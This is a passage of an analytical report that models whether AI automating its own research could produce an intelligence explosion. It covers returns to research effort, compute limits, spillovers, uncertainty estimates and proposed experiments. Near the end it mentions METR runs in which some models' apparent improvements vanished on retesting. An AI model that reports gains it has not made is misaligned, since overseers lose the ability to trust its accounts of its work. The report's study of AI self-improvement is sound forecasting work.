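Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates the share of tasks AI can do from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

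He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The human-only share is then the share of working hours that people spend on tasks longer than the horizon. To estimate how that share falls as the horizon grows, he uses 96 of METR's test tasks that have recorded human completion times. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the total time, and tasks longer than eight hours account for 37%.

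He fits a Pareto distribution to the longer tasks, so the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^−k, and he estimates that k is 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. If 40% of a laboratory's working hours were spent on tasks too long for AI, one doubling would reduce that to 16% and a second to about 6%.

Only the 46% of growth in time horizons that came from software counts, because a software intelligence explosion holds training compute fixed. With time horizons growing at 1.93 log points per year, the capability ratio is:

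r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli gets 3.45 from unrounded inputs, compared with 1.07 for the efficiency ratio. Each doubling of cumulative research effort divides the human-only share by about 2.5, which raises the limit on research effort about 11-fold. Actual research effort rises by much less, because it reaches that limit only if AI labour is unlimited.

The capability condition is met by a large margin, so it can withstand some error. The ratio is still 1.3 if σ is zero, 1.4 if k is 0.52 (the value from a fit to all tasks longer than one hour), and 2.3 if time horizons grow at the slower rate seen since 2019. But if σ is zero and k is 0.52, the ratio falls to about 0.5.

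The estimate of k is fragile because it comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. METR also chose the tasks for testing AI, so their lengths do not show how researchers divide their time. If real research includes many projects that take months and can't be split into shorter tasks, k is lower and capability progresses more slowly. As a check, Tadepalli gets a k of 1.87 from the records of experienced open-source programmers. That sample is also biased, because the study asked programmers for jobs of two hours or less.

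METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. They are scored automatically, have a clearly defined goal, and need little outside context. A system that can do an eight-hour task may not be able to do eight hours of research that depends on months of earlier work.

### What the simulation shows

Tadepalli drew random values for the six inputs 200,000 times to see how often both conditions held:

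| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median capability ratio is well below the baseline because the ranges for σ and k extend further below their baseline values than above them. Capability alone was fast enough in 37% of draws, and efficiency alone in 7%. Both were too slow in the remaining 7%.

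The 49% is the share of draws from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. He warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion, and adds that data this noisy cannot support a precise probability even if the model is correct.

The ranges also leave out some of the disagreement between sources. The range for growth in inference efficiency is 0.42 to 2.02 log points per year, even though an estimate of 0.09 gets a sixth of the weight in the central value. The width of the range is an average of the uncertainties in the individual studies, so it does not increase when the studies disagree with one another. Correcting this would probably not change the 49% much, because the central efficiency ratio is so close to 1, but it would make results well above or below 1 more common.

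His finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to prevent an explosion is more robust. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of draws, and this comparison does not depend on g_R because both ratios are divided by it. Knowing the exact growth rate of inference efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, whereas knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%. The share of draws that produced an explosion rose from zero in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth to 85% in the fastest fifth.

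The model leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could reverse the result. Suppose labour supplies a third of research effort and past effort grew at 1.15 log points per year, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. If the stock of chips is fixed and experiments need as much compute as before, Tadepalli's baseline figures give about 0.26 for efficiency and 0.85 for capability, so both conditions fail.

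The model omits two other things that could make an explosion more likely. AI may become much better than any person at choosing what to study, but the model counts this only as an efficiency gain on one task. That understates its value if better choices also make the other tasks more productive. The model also never reaches full automation, at which point human tasks would no longer limit progress.

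### Spillovers between fields

Assuming a fixed stock of chips and a closed software laboratory helps isolate one form of feedback, but real progress draws on other fields and on growing budgets. In Davidson and colleagues' network model, research in one sector also helps the others, so feedback that is too weak within each sector may be strong enough across the whole network.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up further software progress by 0.8%, and the same is true of chip design. Growth in neither field can accelerate on its own, because that would require a speedup of more than 1%. Now suppose each 1% improvement also speeds up progress in the other field by 0.3%. If both technologies improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates.

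For two sectors that both fall short of 1 on their own, the general condition is:

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) < b₁₂ × b₂₁

Here a₁ and a₂ are the effects within each sector, and b₁₂ and b₂₁ are the effects of each sector on the other. In the example, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.09, so the condition holds. It would fail if the spillovers were below 0.2. With more sectors, economists put all these effects in a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the feedback in the whole network, is above 1.

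The combination can accelerate only if spillovers run in both directions. If better software helped chip designers but better chips did nothing for software research, b₂₁ would be zero. Spillovers matter more for AI than for most technologies because better software can help with chip design and better chips can run more AI researchers.

The sectors could also be companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. An estimate based on one laboratory's feedback could therefore fall below the threshold while progress across the industry accelerated. In the same model, the length of the development cycle limits how fast progress accelerates, and the growing difficulty of research can later end the acceleration.

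### Reinvested revenue

More capable AI can also bring in more revenue, which its developer can spend on chips to train better models and run more experiments. Davidson and colleagues include this economic feedback as well as the spillovers. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a version of the condition that shows how much revenue could add. Suppose each ECI point lets AI companies spend 5% more on compute, a figure chosen only for illustration, and ignore any effect on data. The sum of three terms must then be above 1:

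- Software feedback contributes r × p × q, or 0.56 with the reported fourfold productivity gain.
- Larger training runs contribute 0.05 × q, or 0.33.
- More compute for research contributes r × 0.05 × q × 0.67, or 0.22, if compute supplies two thirds of research effort.

The total is 1.1, so feedback from revenue would make progress accelerate instead of fizzling out. The example assumes that compute investment rises in proportion to income, and it keeps the generous fourfold figure. Adjusting the gain for labour's share of research lowers the first term to 0.19 and the total to about 0.74.

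More capable AI already brings AI companies more revenue, though how much more is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite data showing that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors rather than customers still fund most of their spending. The evidence that AI affects the whole economy is much weaker. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

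Local opposition can also stop companies from turning money into compute. *The Economist* reported that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Even without such obstacles, companies can deploy better software much faster than they can build data centres, so feedback through revenue is slower than feedback through software.

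In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI has already automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The six years start from that level of automation, not from today. In this simulation, even modest automation elsewhere can be enough once software research no longer needs people. Hardware and investment can also grow, so the simulation does not describe a software intelligence explosion.

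Tasks that AI cannot do might still hold back progress. Davidson and colleagues conclude that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This condition is similar to Tadepalli's condition for capability, and it means that the speed of automation matters as much as the share of work already automated.

### The historical ratio in each model

All three models have to estimate how quickly research gets harder, but they use the past in different ways.

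| Model | Part played by past growth rates | Main additional input | Chips fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Set r at 1, one of three factors | Research effort gained per ECI point | Yes |
| Tadepalli | Give an efficiency ratio of 1.07 and a capability ratio of 3.45 | Lengths of research tasks and substitution between them | Yes |
| Davidson and colleagues | Set the simulation's trends in AI progress | Spillovers, reinvestment and automation in each sector | No |

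With chips held fixed, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback since early 2025, while people still did much of the work, has been about half as strong as an explosion requires. Tadepalli finds an explosion in about half of the draws, using conditions that describe what eventually happens as AI takes over nearly all tasks. These results are compatible because the feedback could be too weak today and still meet Tadepalli's conditions later.

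An error in the estimated growth of research effort would change both results. If effort grew at 0.55 log points per year instead of 1.10, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues would give an r of 2. The threshold would fall from 15% to about 8% per ECI point, just below the 9% implied by the fourfold productivity gain. If Tadepalli's figure for effort growth were also twice the true rate, both of his ratios would double, and the efficiency ratio would be 2.1 instead of barely above 1.

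A network model needs a different correction because past growth in software efficiency already includes gains from spillovers, such as ideas that laboratories took from university research. Dividing that growth by the growth in laboratory staff credits all of it to the laboratories' own work. If an analyst puts the resulting r into a network model and then adds spillovers, the model counts those gains twice and overstates the likelihood of an explosion.

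## Whether the past ratio will hold after automation

Every estimate of r comes from years when people did most of the research and laboratories kept buying chips. The ratio of growth rates may have misstated r even in those years, and r may change once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

### Growth out of balance

Dividing growth rates gives r only if software efficiency grows at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a reasonable benchmark for the past because algorithmic progress has been smooth and steady. But research effort has grown less steadily. Hiring sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and software growth takes years to adjust to such a change.

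Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and both software efficiency and research effort grow at 0.30 log points per year. Growth in effort then jumps to 0.86, Tadepalli's figure for the years since late 2022. Software growth starts to rise towards 0.86, but until it gets there the ratio is too low:

| Years after the jump | Software growth, log points per year | Ratio to effort growth |
|---|---|---|
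| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

An analyst who averaged software growth over the first three years would estimate r at 0.64.

For a given λ, the percentage error is the same whatever the true r is, so a rough correction is possible. The r of 1.36 came from price data for April 2024 to November 2025, a period centered a little over two years after ChatGPT's release. If hiring jumped as in the example, the ratio was then about 78% of the true r, so the true r would be 1.7. With λ at 0.5, software growth adjusts more slowly and the true r would be 2.3. The jump may have been smaller, though. If effort was already growing at 0.52, the rate implied by the count of language-model papers, the corrected r is only 1.5 with λ at 1.

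The bias runs the other way when software growth is slowing, as it probably was for Stockfish. A more general correction works in both directions:

r = g_A / (g_R − a/λ)

Here a is the yearly change in the logarithm of g_A. Two years after the jump in the example, software growth is 0.64 and a is 0.22, so r is 0.64 / (0.86 − 0.22), or 1. For real AI software, a is hard to measure because the published growth rates for different years also differ in method and scope.

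Growth would not be balanced after automation unless r were exactly 1, and Cunningham and colleagues do not expect it to stay balanced if AI speeds up its own development. A past estimate of r could still be used, because the prediction only requires λ and β to stay constant. But new estimates would be harder to make, because analysts could no longer rely on simple division.

### Progress that depends on larger training runs

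The retraining experiments suggest that most software gains between 2012 and 2023 came from inventions that work better with more compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the capability of a model, T is the compute used to train it, and A is the quality of the available algorithms. If A is 50 and T is 100, C is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles C to 10,000, but doubling it again to 200 leaves C unchanged, because the training run is too small to benefit. If the developer then doubles T to 200, C rises to 40,000.

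An analyst who observes only C and T would usually calculate software efficiency as C/T. In the last step, C/T rises from 100 to 200, so software efficiency seems to have doubled although nobody has invented anything new. If laboratories always had better algorithms than they could fully use, measured software efficiency would grow exactly as fast as training compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or about 1.5 log points a year. Dividing that by 0.86 gives an r of 1.7. Yet with T fixed, C could never rise above T², however much research was done.

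The real dependence on scale is weaker than this, but the bias is in the same direction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concludes that r would be lower than past data suggest if compute were fixed or growing slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that if algorithms advanced independently of compute, researchers might by now know which designs would lead to superintelligence and lack only the chips to use them. They know of no such designs, perhaps because nobody has a reason to look for algorithms too large to use, or a way to test them. Growing compute may be why researchers found algorithms that suit large training runs. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of the runs available to them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

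This is a good reason to expect research to change direction, but returns in the new direction could still be low. Gains that do not depend on scale grew at only 0.09 log points per year, or 0.23 with better data and tokens included. Dividing by the 0.52 growth in papers gives an r of 0.17 or 0.44. A small share of researchers working on such improvements would not by itself explain these low values. If that share had stayed at 5%, the number of people working on them would have grown as fast as the whole field, and slow progress would still indicate a low r. The reply is therefore strongest if the share was falling. It may well have been, since the leading laboratories were moving to ever larger training runs, but nobody has measured it.

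### When success attracts researchers

Better software can lead to more research as well as result from it, because success brings in money for more staff and chips. OpenAI's faster hiring after ChatGPT's release may be an example.

This biases the ratio if software also improved for reasons other than research effort, such as larger training runs or ideas from other fields. If research effort is the only source of software progress, software grows r times as fast as effort regardless of why the laboratories hired researchers, and the ratio is not biased.

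In an extreme case, extra researchers contribute nothing, software efficiency grows at 1.0 log points per year for other reasons, and laboratories increase research effort by 0.8% for each 1% improvement. Effort then grows at 0.8 log points per year, so the ratio of software growth to effort growth is 1.25. This ratio reflects how strongly funding responds to success, while the true r is zero. If research produced half of the software growth, and the other half made further research neither easier nor harder, r would be 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

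The ratio could also be too low. According to Cunningham and colleagues, laboratories' budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. Laboratories may therefore hire in anticipation of progress that has not happened yet, which would lower the ratio until software growth catches up.

The extreme case is unlikely. Chan and colleagues think AI progress would slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers, and including research effort significantly improved the fit to the chess data. But chess is the only software field where that test has been possible, and even there Erdil and colleagues could not rule out causation in both directions. For language models, the upward bias could range from negligible to large enough to move r below 1.

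### Falling returns near the limits of software

Even a correct estimate of past returns would not hold forever. Forethought points out that r must be zero at the physical limit of software, where research can no longer improve it. So r must fall below 1 before software reaches that limit, after which progress slows.

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold gain in software efficiency. Starting from their value of 1.7, r would reach 1 after about 4.1 tenfold gains (0.7/0.17), when software is roughly 13,000 times as efficient.

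However, they expect r to have fallen to 1.2 by the time of full automation. At the same rate of decline, r would reach 1 after a further 15-fold improvement, or about four doublings. The table gives the highest speed of progress relative to the speed just after automation, with λ at 1:

| r just after automation | Change in r | Further gain before acceleration ends | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
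| 1.7 | Falls by 0.17 per tenfold gain | 13,000-fold | 10 times |
| 1.2 | Falls by 0.17 per tenfold gain | 15-fold | 1.3 times |
| 1.2 | Constant up to a limit | 10 million-fold | 15 times |

In the middle row, which uses Davidson and Houlden's central values, r is above 1 but progress barely accelerates. Progress could still be very fast, but nearly all the extra speed would come from the initial jump in research labour from automation.

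The steady decline is an assumption, and the last row shows how much the result depends on it. In that row, the limit is about as far away as in the middle row, but returns stay constant until software reaches it. No data on AI software show which pattern is closer to the truth, because a single average growth rate is not enough to tell whether r is falling.

The distance to the limit is also uncertain. Forethought sees no reason to expect the first AI systems that can automate AI research to be close to it. Humans were the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and are presumably not the most intelligent that could exist. The first AI systems that can automate AI research will also probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. Forethought adds that r will have fallen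 less if full automation arrives sooner, which would make an explosion more likely.

Some parts of AI development can improve much less than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that if low-level code uses a chip at 50% efficiency, even perfect code can only double the speed. They also think better filtering of training text is probably a one-off gain. This matters because better data may explain much of past software progress. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

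Laboratories can replace some of that text by having models attempt tasks and training them on the results. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer quickly. AI research shares this advantage to some extent, because AI systems can run quick tests of many changes to see which help. Feedback is slower and more expensive in fields such as biology, so a model could get much better at AI research without improving as much elsewhere.

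### From thousands of researchers to millions

The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run AI systems equivalent to at least millions of researchers. No past record includes an increase that large, so even a modest error in λ would greatly change the predicted speed.

Assuming a constant λ may also be wrong. It implies that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit, but some problems have to be solved in sequence. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion could produce.

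Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual inference from past growth rates leaves out limits on how much research can happen in parallel. If such limits exist, the outcome depends on another parameter as well as r.

A hypothetical project that takes a team 12 months shows why past data might not reveal the problem. Nine months of the work can be divided among any number of people, but the other three consist of steps that must be done one after another. A team twice as large finishes in 7.5 months, which is 1.6 times as fast and corresponds to a λ of 0.68. An analyst who applied that λ to a team a thousand times as large would predict a 108-fold speed-up, but the actual speed-up would be only about four-fold, because the project would still take just over three months.

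λ could also fall gradually. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is about technology in general, suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might first divide up the tasks that are easiest to divide. The remaining tasks would then benefit less from extra researchers. Since r is λ/β, it would fall too. With β at 0.83, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.75 would reduce r from 1.2 to 0.9.

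This objection is weaker if AI researchers become faster or more capable instead of just more numerous. If they think four times as fast, three months of reasoning in which each step depends on the last takes about three weeks. Better judgement can also let them skip unnecessary steps. However, faster thinking does not shorten the wait for an experiment, and the longest experiments in AI are usually training runs.

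### The length of training runs

According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor takes three months to train, progress cannot keep accelerating, however many researchers there are. Past growth rates provide little evidence of this limit, because software efficiency took many months to double anyway.

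Forethought thinks training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could make the next run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. A three-month run would be followed by one of one month, then one of ten days. If this pattern continued, all the runs together would take less than five months.

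But shortening training runs in this way leaves less of each gain for better models. If a tenfold gain out of every 30-fold gain goes to better models, that is only 68% of the total in log points. If only that part increases research labour, an r of 1.2 falls to an effective 0.81, and progress slows down. With an r of 1.2, laboratories can use at most a sixth of each gain, in log points, for shorter runs if progress is to keep accelerating. Using a tenth would leave an effective r of 1.08, but each 30-fold gain would then make training only 1.4 times faster, and all the runs together would take a little over ten months. Forethought acknowledges that keeping r above 1 might leave no room for training runs to keep getting shorter.

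Laboratories have other ways to save time. They can repeatedly improve the same model after its initial training, or develop better scaffolding. It is unknown whether these methods could produce improvements for long without a new large training run. Laboratories also choose how long a training run lasts, partly by weighing the price of compute against the risk that the model will be out of date when it is finished. Faster progress would favour shorter runs.

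### The pace of progress in 2025 and 2026

AI's growing role in research now allows a first check of these models. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI did by itself, under only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%.

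Progress in the models themselves has been much steadier. Based on Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the period. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, reported no sustained, AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress.

To judge what this means, we can calculate how much faster the index should have risen. Suppose software efficiency and the research effort from people and chips both grew at 1.10 log points per year before AI began to help, and λ and β are both 1. The index rises by 15 points a year, and each log point of software efficiency adds 6.5 points. If AI's help grows with the index, the index should speed up as follows after one year:

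| Effect of AI on research | Extra effort growth, log points per year | Extra ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour twice as productive over 16 points, labour a third of effort | 0.22 | 1 |
| Labour four times as productive over 16 points, labour a third of effort | 0.43 | 2 |
| All research four times as productive over 16 points | 1.30 | 7 |
| 15% more research effort per point, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration | 2.31 | 14 |

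The last two rows are slightly too low because they ignore the further help from an index that is rising faster.

In such a short record, an extra one or two points a year would be hard to distinguish from steady growth, but an extra seven or fourteen should be visible. The index's steady growth is therefore evidence that AI had not made the whole research process four times as productive by 2026. Engineers could still have become much more productive if experiments continued to limit the overall pace.

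The evidence about r is much weaker. When AI first adds to research effort, the growth rate of software rises by λ times the extra growth in effort. r matters only later, as the extra progress makes research harder. If r were 2 instead of 1, with the same initial software growth, the extra two points in the second row would become about three. Uncertainty about how much AI helps has a larger effect than that.

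Three other things could hide an acceleration in software:

- New models reflect research from many months earlier. Most of the increase in AI's share of Anthropic's research came too late to affect the scores available in September 2026.
- Growth in training compute may have slowed, which would offset faster software progress. Cunningham and colleagues say that data on the compute used to train models since 2024 are scarce.
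- AI may be speeding up narrow kinds of progress, such as optimising code, that have little effect on an index of general capability. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

Anyone who updates r with data from 2026 will face the problem of unbalanced growth again. In the third row, AI raises the growth of research effort from 1.10 to 2.40 log points per year. An analyst who counted all of that effort while software was still growing at 1.10 would get a ratio of 0.46, although the true r is 1. An analyst who left out AI labour would get 1 at first, but nearly 2 a year later.

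## Stating the uncertainty and reducing it

Most published estimates of r include a range, but it usually covers only errors in the data. The choice of model can change the result more than those errors do, so researchers have to report the uncertainty from each separately.

### Errors in a ratio

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

ln r = ln g_A − ln g_R

If the errors in the two growth rates are independent, the variance of ln r is the sum of the variances of their logarithms. A small standard deviation in a logarithm is roughly a percentage error in the original quantity, so 0.05 means about 5%.

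Tadepalli's inputs make a convenient example. He puts software growth at 0.92 log points per year with a log standard deviation of 0.40. For effort growth he takes 0.86, spread evenly on a log scale from 0.64 to 1.15. The standard deviation of an even spread is its width divided by the square root of 12:

ln(1.15 / 0.64) / √12 ≈ 0.17

√(0.40² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.43

The central value of r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 2.5. In logarithms, the central value is only 0.07, or 0.16 standard deviations, above the threshold of 1, so the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 56%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from software growth, so knowing effort growth exactly would reduce the standard deviation of log r only from 0.43 to 0.40.

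To be 90% confident that r is above 1, an analyst needs a central value 1.28 standard deviations above 1. If the central value stayed at 1.07, the standard deviation would have to fall to 0.07/1.28, or about 0.055. This is about 5% of the central value and an eighth of the present standard deviation. Reaching it by averaging independent studies of the present quality would take almost 70 times as many studies.

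But better data would probably also move the central value, so much less precision might be enough. For example, if a new study estimated software growth at 1.17 with an error of 10%, and the uncertainty about effort stayed the same, r would be 1.36 and the chance that it exceeds 1 would be about 94%.

### When the sources disagree

The figure of 0.40 is too small because Tadepalli averages the errors of his four sources for software growth, which leaves out the more than tenfold gap between the sources.

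Suppose one study estimates growth at 0.1 and another at 1.0, each to within 10%. Averaging both the rates and the errors gives 0.55 to within 10%, which is outside both studies' ranges.

An analyst can instead treat each source as possibly correct and use its weight as the probability that it is. With Tadepalli's weights, the chance that r exceeds 1 hardly changes, at 57%. But the chance that r is below 0.2 rises from less than one in 10,000 to about 16%, and almost all of that 16% comes from the lowest rate.

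Even this treats the four rates as measurements of one quantity, when they measure different quantities. It is more informative to report r for each source (about 0.10, 1.07, 1.15 and 1.36) and argue about which source fits the question.

### Doubt about the model

No interval calculated in this way includes doubt about which inputs count as research effort, or how much AI labour better software supplies. The table keeps the same software growth and the same error of 0.43, and changes only the model:

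| Assumption | Value to compare with 1 | Chance that it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort is researchers only, and doubling efficiency doubles AI labour | 1.07 | 56% |
| The same, but doubling efficiency raises AI labour by only 41% | 0.53 | 7% |
| The same, but doubling efficiency quadruples AI labour | 2.1 | 96% |
| Effort includes compute, chips are fixed, and experiments need as much compute as before | 0.26 | Under 1% |

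Tadepalli's range for effort growth slightly reflects the last row. Its upper end, 1.15, is Ho and Whitfill's figure for researchers and compute together, and he set the lower end by going the same distance down on a log scale. But this changes only the denominator and leaves out the larger correction, which is that a fixed supply of chips would hold back future effort.

Every row also assumes that r stays constant. If r fell by 0.17 with each tenfold gain in software efficiency, as Forethought assumes, a value of 1.07 would drop below 1 before efficiency tripled.

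To get a single probability, an analyst has to weight the rows. Equal weights on the first and last rows give about 28%, but that number depends far more on the weights than on any measurement. Stating the assumptions before each estimate is clearer. If effort means researchers alone and doubling efficiency doubles AI labour, r is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 2.5. If experiments need as much compute as before and the number of chips is fixed, the comparable figure is about 0.26.

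### A checklist for published estimates

1. Do the software and effort figures cover the same field and the same years? Tadepalli calls his own ratio mismatched, because most of his staff data start in late 2022 and his price data in April 2024.
2. Is the efficiency that of training or of inference?
3. Does research effort include compute? If it does, and the prediction is for a fixed stock of chips, the analyst also has to allow for experiment compute that no longer grows.
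4. How much AI labour does a doubling of efficiency supply? An estimate that gives no figure usually assumes one doubling.
5. Does the stated range cover choices of model, or only errors in the data? Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is wholly above 1. After their own correction for compute, which divides by three, it runs from 0.36 to 1.07.

### Randomised budgets for research teams

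Tadepalli finds that software growth is the largest source of uncertainty, but his model leaves out experiment compute. If we are also unsure of the model, the role of compute matters at least as much, and past growth rates provide little evidence about it.

Ho and Whitfill propose to measure it by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the amount of labour as well. With s as compute's share of research effort, the idea production function predicts the results:

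- Doubling a team's compute multiplies its rate of progress by 2^(λs).
- Doubling its labour multiplies the rate by 2^(λ(1−s)).
- Doubling both multiplies it by 2^λ.

These comparisons give λ and s separately and test how well labour can replace compute. If doubling both inputs achieves more than the product of the two separate effects, the elasticity of substitution is below 1, and scarce chips would increasingly limit what extra researchers can do. The experiment would not measure β, because no team would improve the software enough to make further progress much harder. But once λ is known, β can be calculated from the historical ratio.

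Random assignment matters because successful projects tend to attract resources. For example, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs of AI agents, holding the agent and model fixed within each group, and found a rank correlation of 0.55 between the share of the compute budget used and the final score. Compute may not have raised the scores, since an agent whose search is going well may continue for that reason. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget still completed the full 40 experiments, using methods that needed less compute.

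Cunningham and colleagues call the human experiment expensive, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose that equally funded teams typically differ in output by a factor of two, that λ is 1, and that half the teams get ten times as much compute as the rest. The better-funded teams should make 2.5 times as much progress if compute's elasticity is 0.4 (Greenblatt's figure) and 4.7 times as much if it is 0.67 (from Ho and Whitfill's calculation). Distinguishing between these two elasticities would take about 20 teams. If each team had three researchers working for three months at $150 an hour, labour alone would cost about $4.5 million, and leading laboratories pay much more than $150 an hour.

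The experiment would still answer only part of the question. Teams that lose compute for three months have little time to find methods that suit their smaller budget, so the result would probably overstate how much they depend on compute. The experiment would also vary the ratio of labour to compute only about tenfold, far less than automation could.

### AI agents in place of people

Cunningham and colleagues suggest running the same experiment with AI labour instead, which would be cheaper. This would measure the kind of labour an automated laboratory would use, although today's agents may depend on compute differently from later ones.

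Tools for this kind of experiment already exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is an environment in which agents try to improve AI models. Each agent has a budget to spend on generating data, training candidate models or evaluating them. When the budget runs out, even a training run in progress stops. An experimenter can change the budget while keeping the task and scoring the same, and see how the results change.

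*TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. The researcher, whether human or AI, proposes and interprets experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them on a single chip, with 40 GPU hours and a 120-hour time limit. Repeating the test with 10 and 100 GPU hours would fit within the same time limit and show whether scarce compute slows people and AI systems equally.

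Such tests cost little by the standards of AI research. One pass through the benchmark in *ResearchGym* (2026) costs a little over $300 in model fees and about $360 in GPU time, so 100 passes would cost around $66,000. But tasks chosen because they need little compute could make compute look unimportant. According to *ResearchGym*, a larger GPU would speed up experiments on its tasks without significantly raising scores.

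The closest thing to a completed experiment is METR's NanoGPT study (2026), which defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people start to give better value than the agent. In six expensive runs, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

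METR's runs are relevant to how research effort responds to extra AI labour, but they cannot separate labour from compute because METR did not set a budget for each. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. This range would estimate compute's share if the agents had spent efficiently, but METR thinks they probably did not, because they had constant access to four groups of GPUs.

The human side of the comparison is also relevant to r. As METR (2026) noted in April, the public NanoGPT record shows the improvements and, roughly, the effort behind them, so it passes the first check on the list. In the July study, the effort behind each successful contribution and the percentage speed-up from it seemed to have stayed fairly stable since January 2025. Taken literally, this stability would put β near zero and r far above 1. METR found it surprising, and the evidence is thin, consisting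 of two interviews and an AI model's guesses about how long each contribution took. Failed attempts may also have become more common without appearing in the record.

### Tests at several scales

Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would limit them less. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales because better algorithms may raise capability less than an equal gain in training compute does.

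The estimate of r depends on the scale at which progress is measured. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the retraining evidence as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. With effort growing at 0.86 log points per year, these rates give r values of 0.47 and 1.07.

To measure this more precisely, a laboratory could train models with the methods of different years at several sizes. With four sizes, each using ten times the compute of the one before, the largest would use 90% of the compute. A university could afford the test without the largest size, but would again have to extrapolate from smaller models. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

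Their third proposal is to control algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much of past software growth came from better data. Patel and Han have since done a version of this. Each combination of training recipe and dataset needs its own training run, so five recipes and five datasets take 25 runs at every model size.

### Asking research managers

Cunningham and colleagues describe a survey as the cheapest option. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. These are the same comparisons as in the randomised experiment, but the survey would take only a few hours of managers' time. If the answers were 17%, 38% and 62%, λ would be about 0.7 and compute's share about two thirds.

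The drawback is that well-informed people disagree widely about such questions. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall AI progress would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that it would be enough for the same people to work about five times as fast. These figures imply elasticities of overall progress to labour of 0.19 and 0.43. A survey should therefore report the spread of answers as well as the average, and ask whether managers are thinking of the next month or of a laboratory that has had time to adapt.

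### What laboratories could publish

Some of the missing numbers need no experiment, because laboratories already have them. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would like companies to release:

| Figure requested | Term it would pin down | Closest figure available by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Growth of research labour | Estimates of total staff |
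| Experiment compute by type of work and year | Growth of compute and its share of effort | Estimates for single years |
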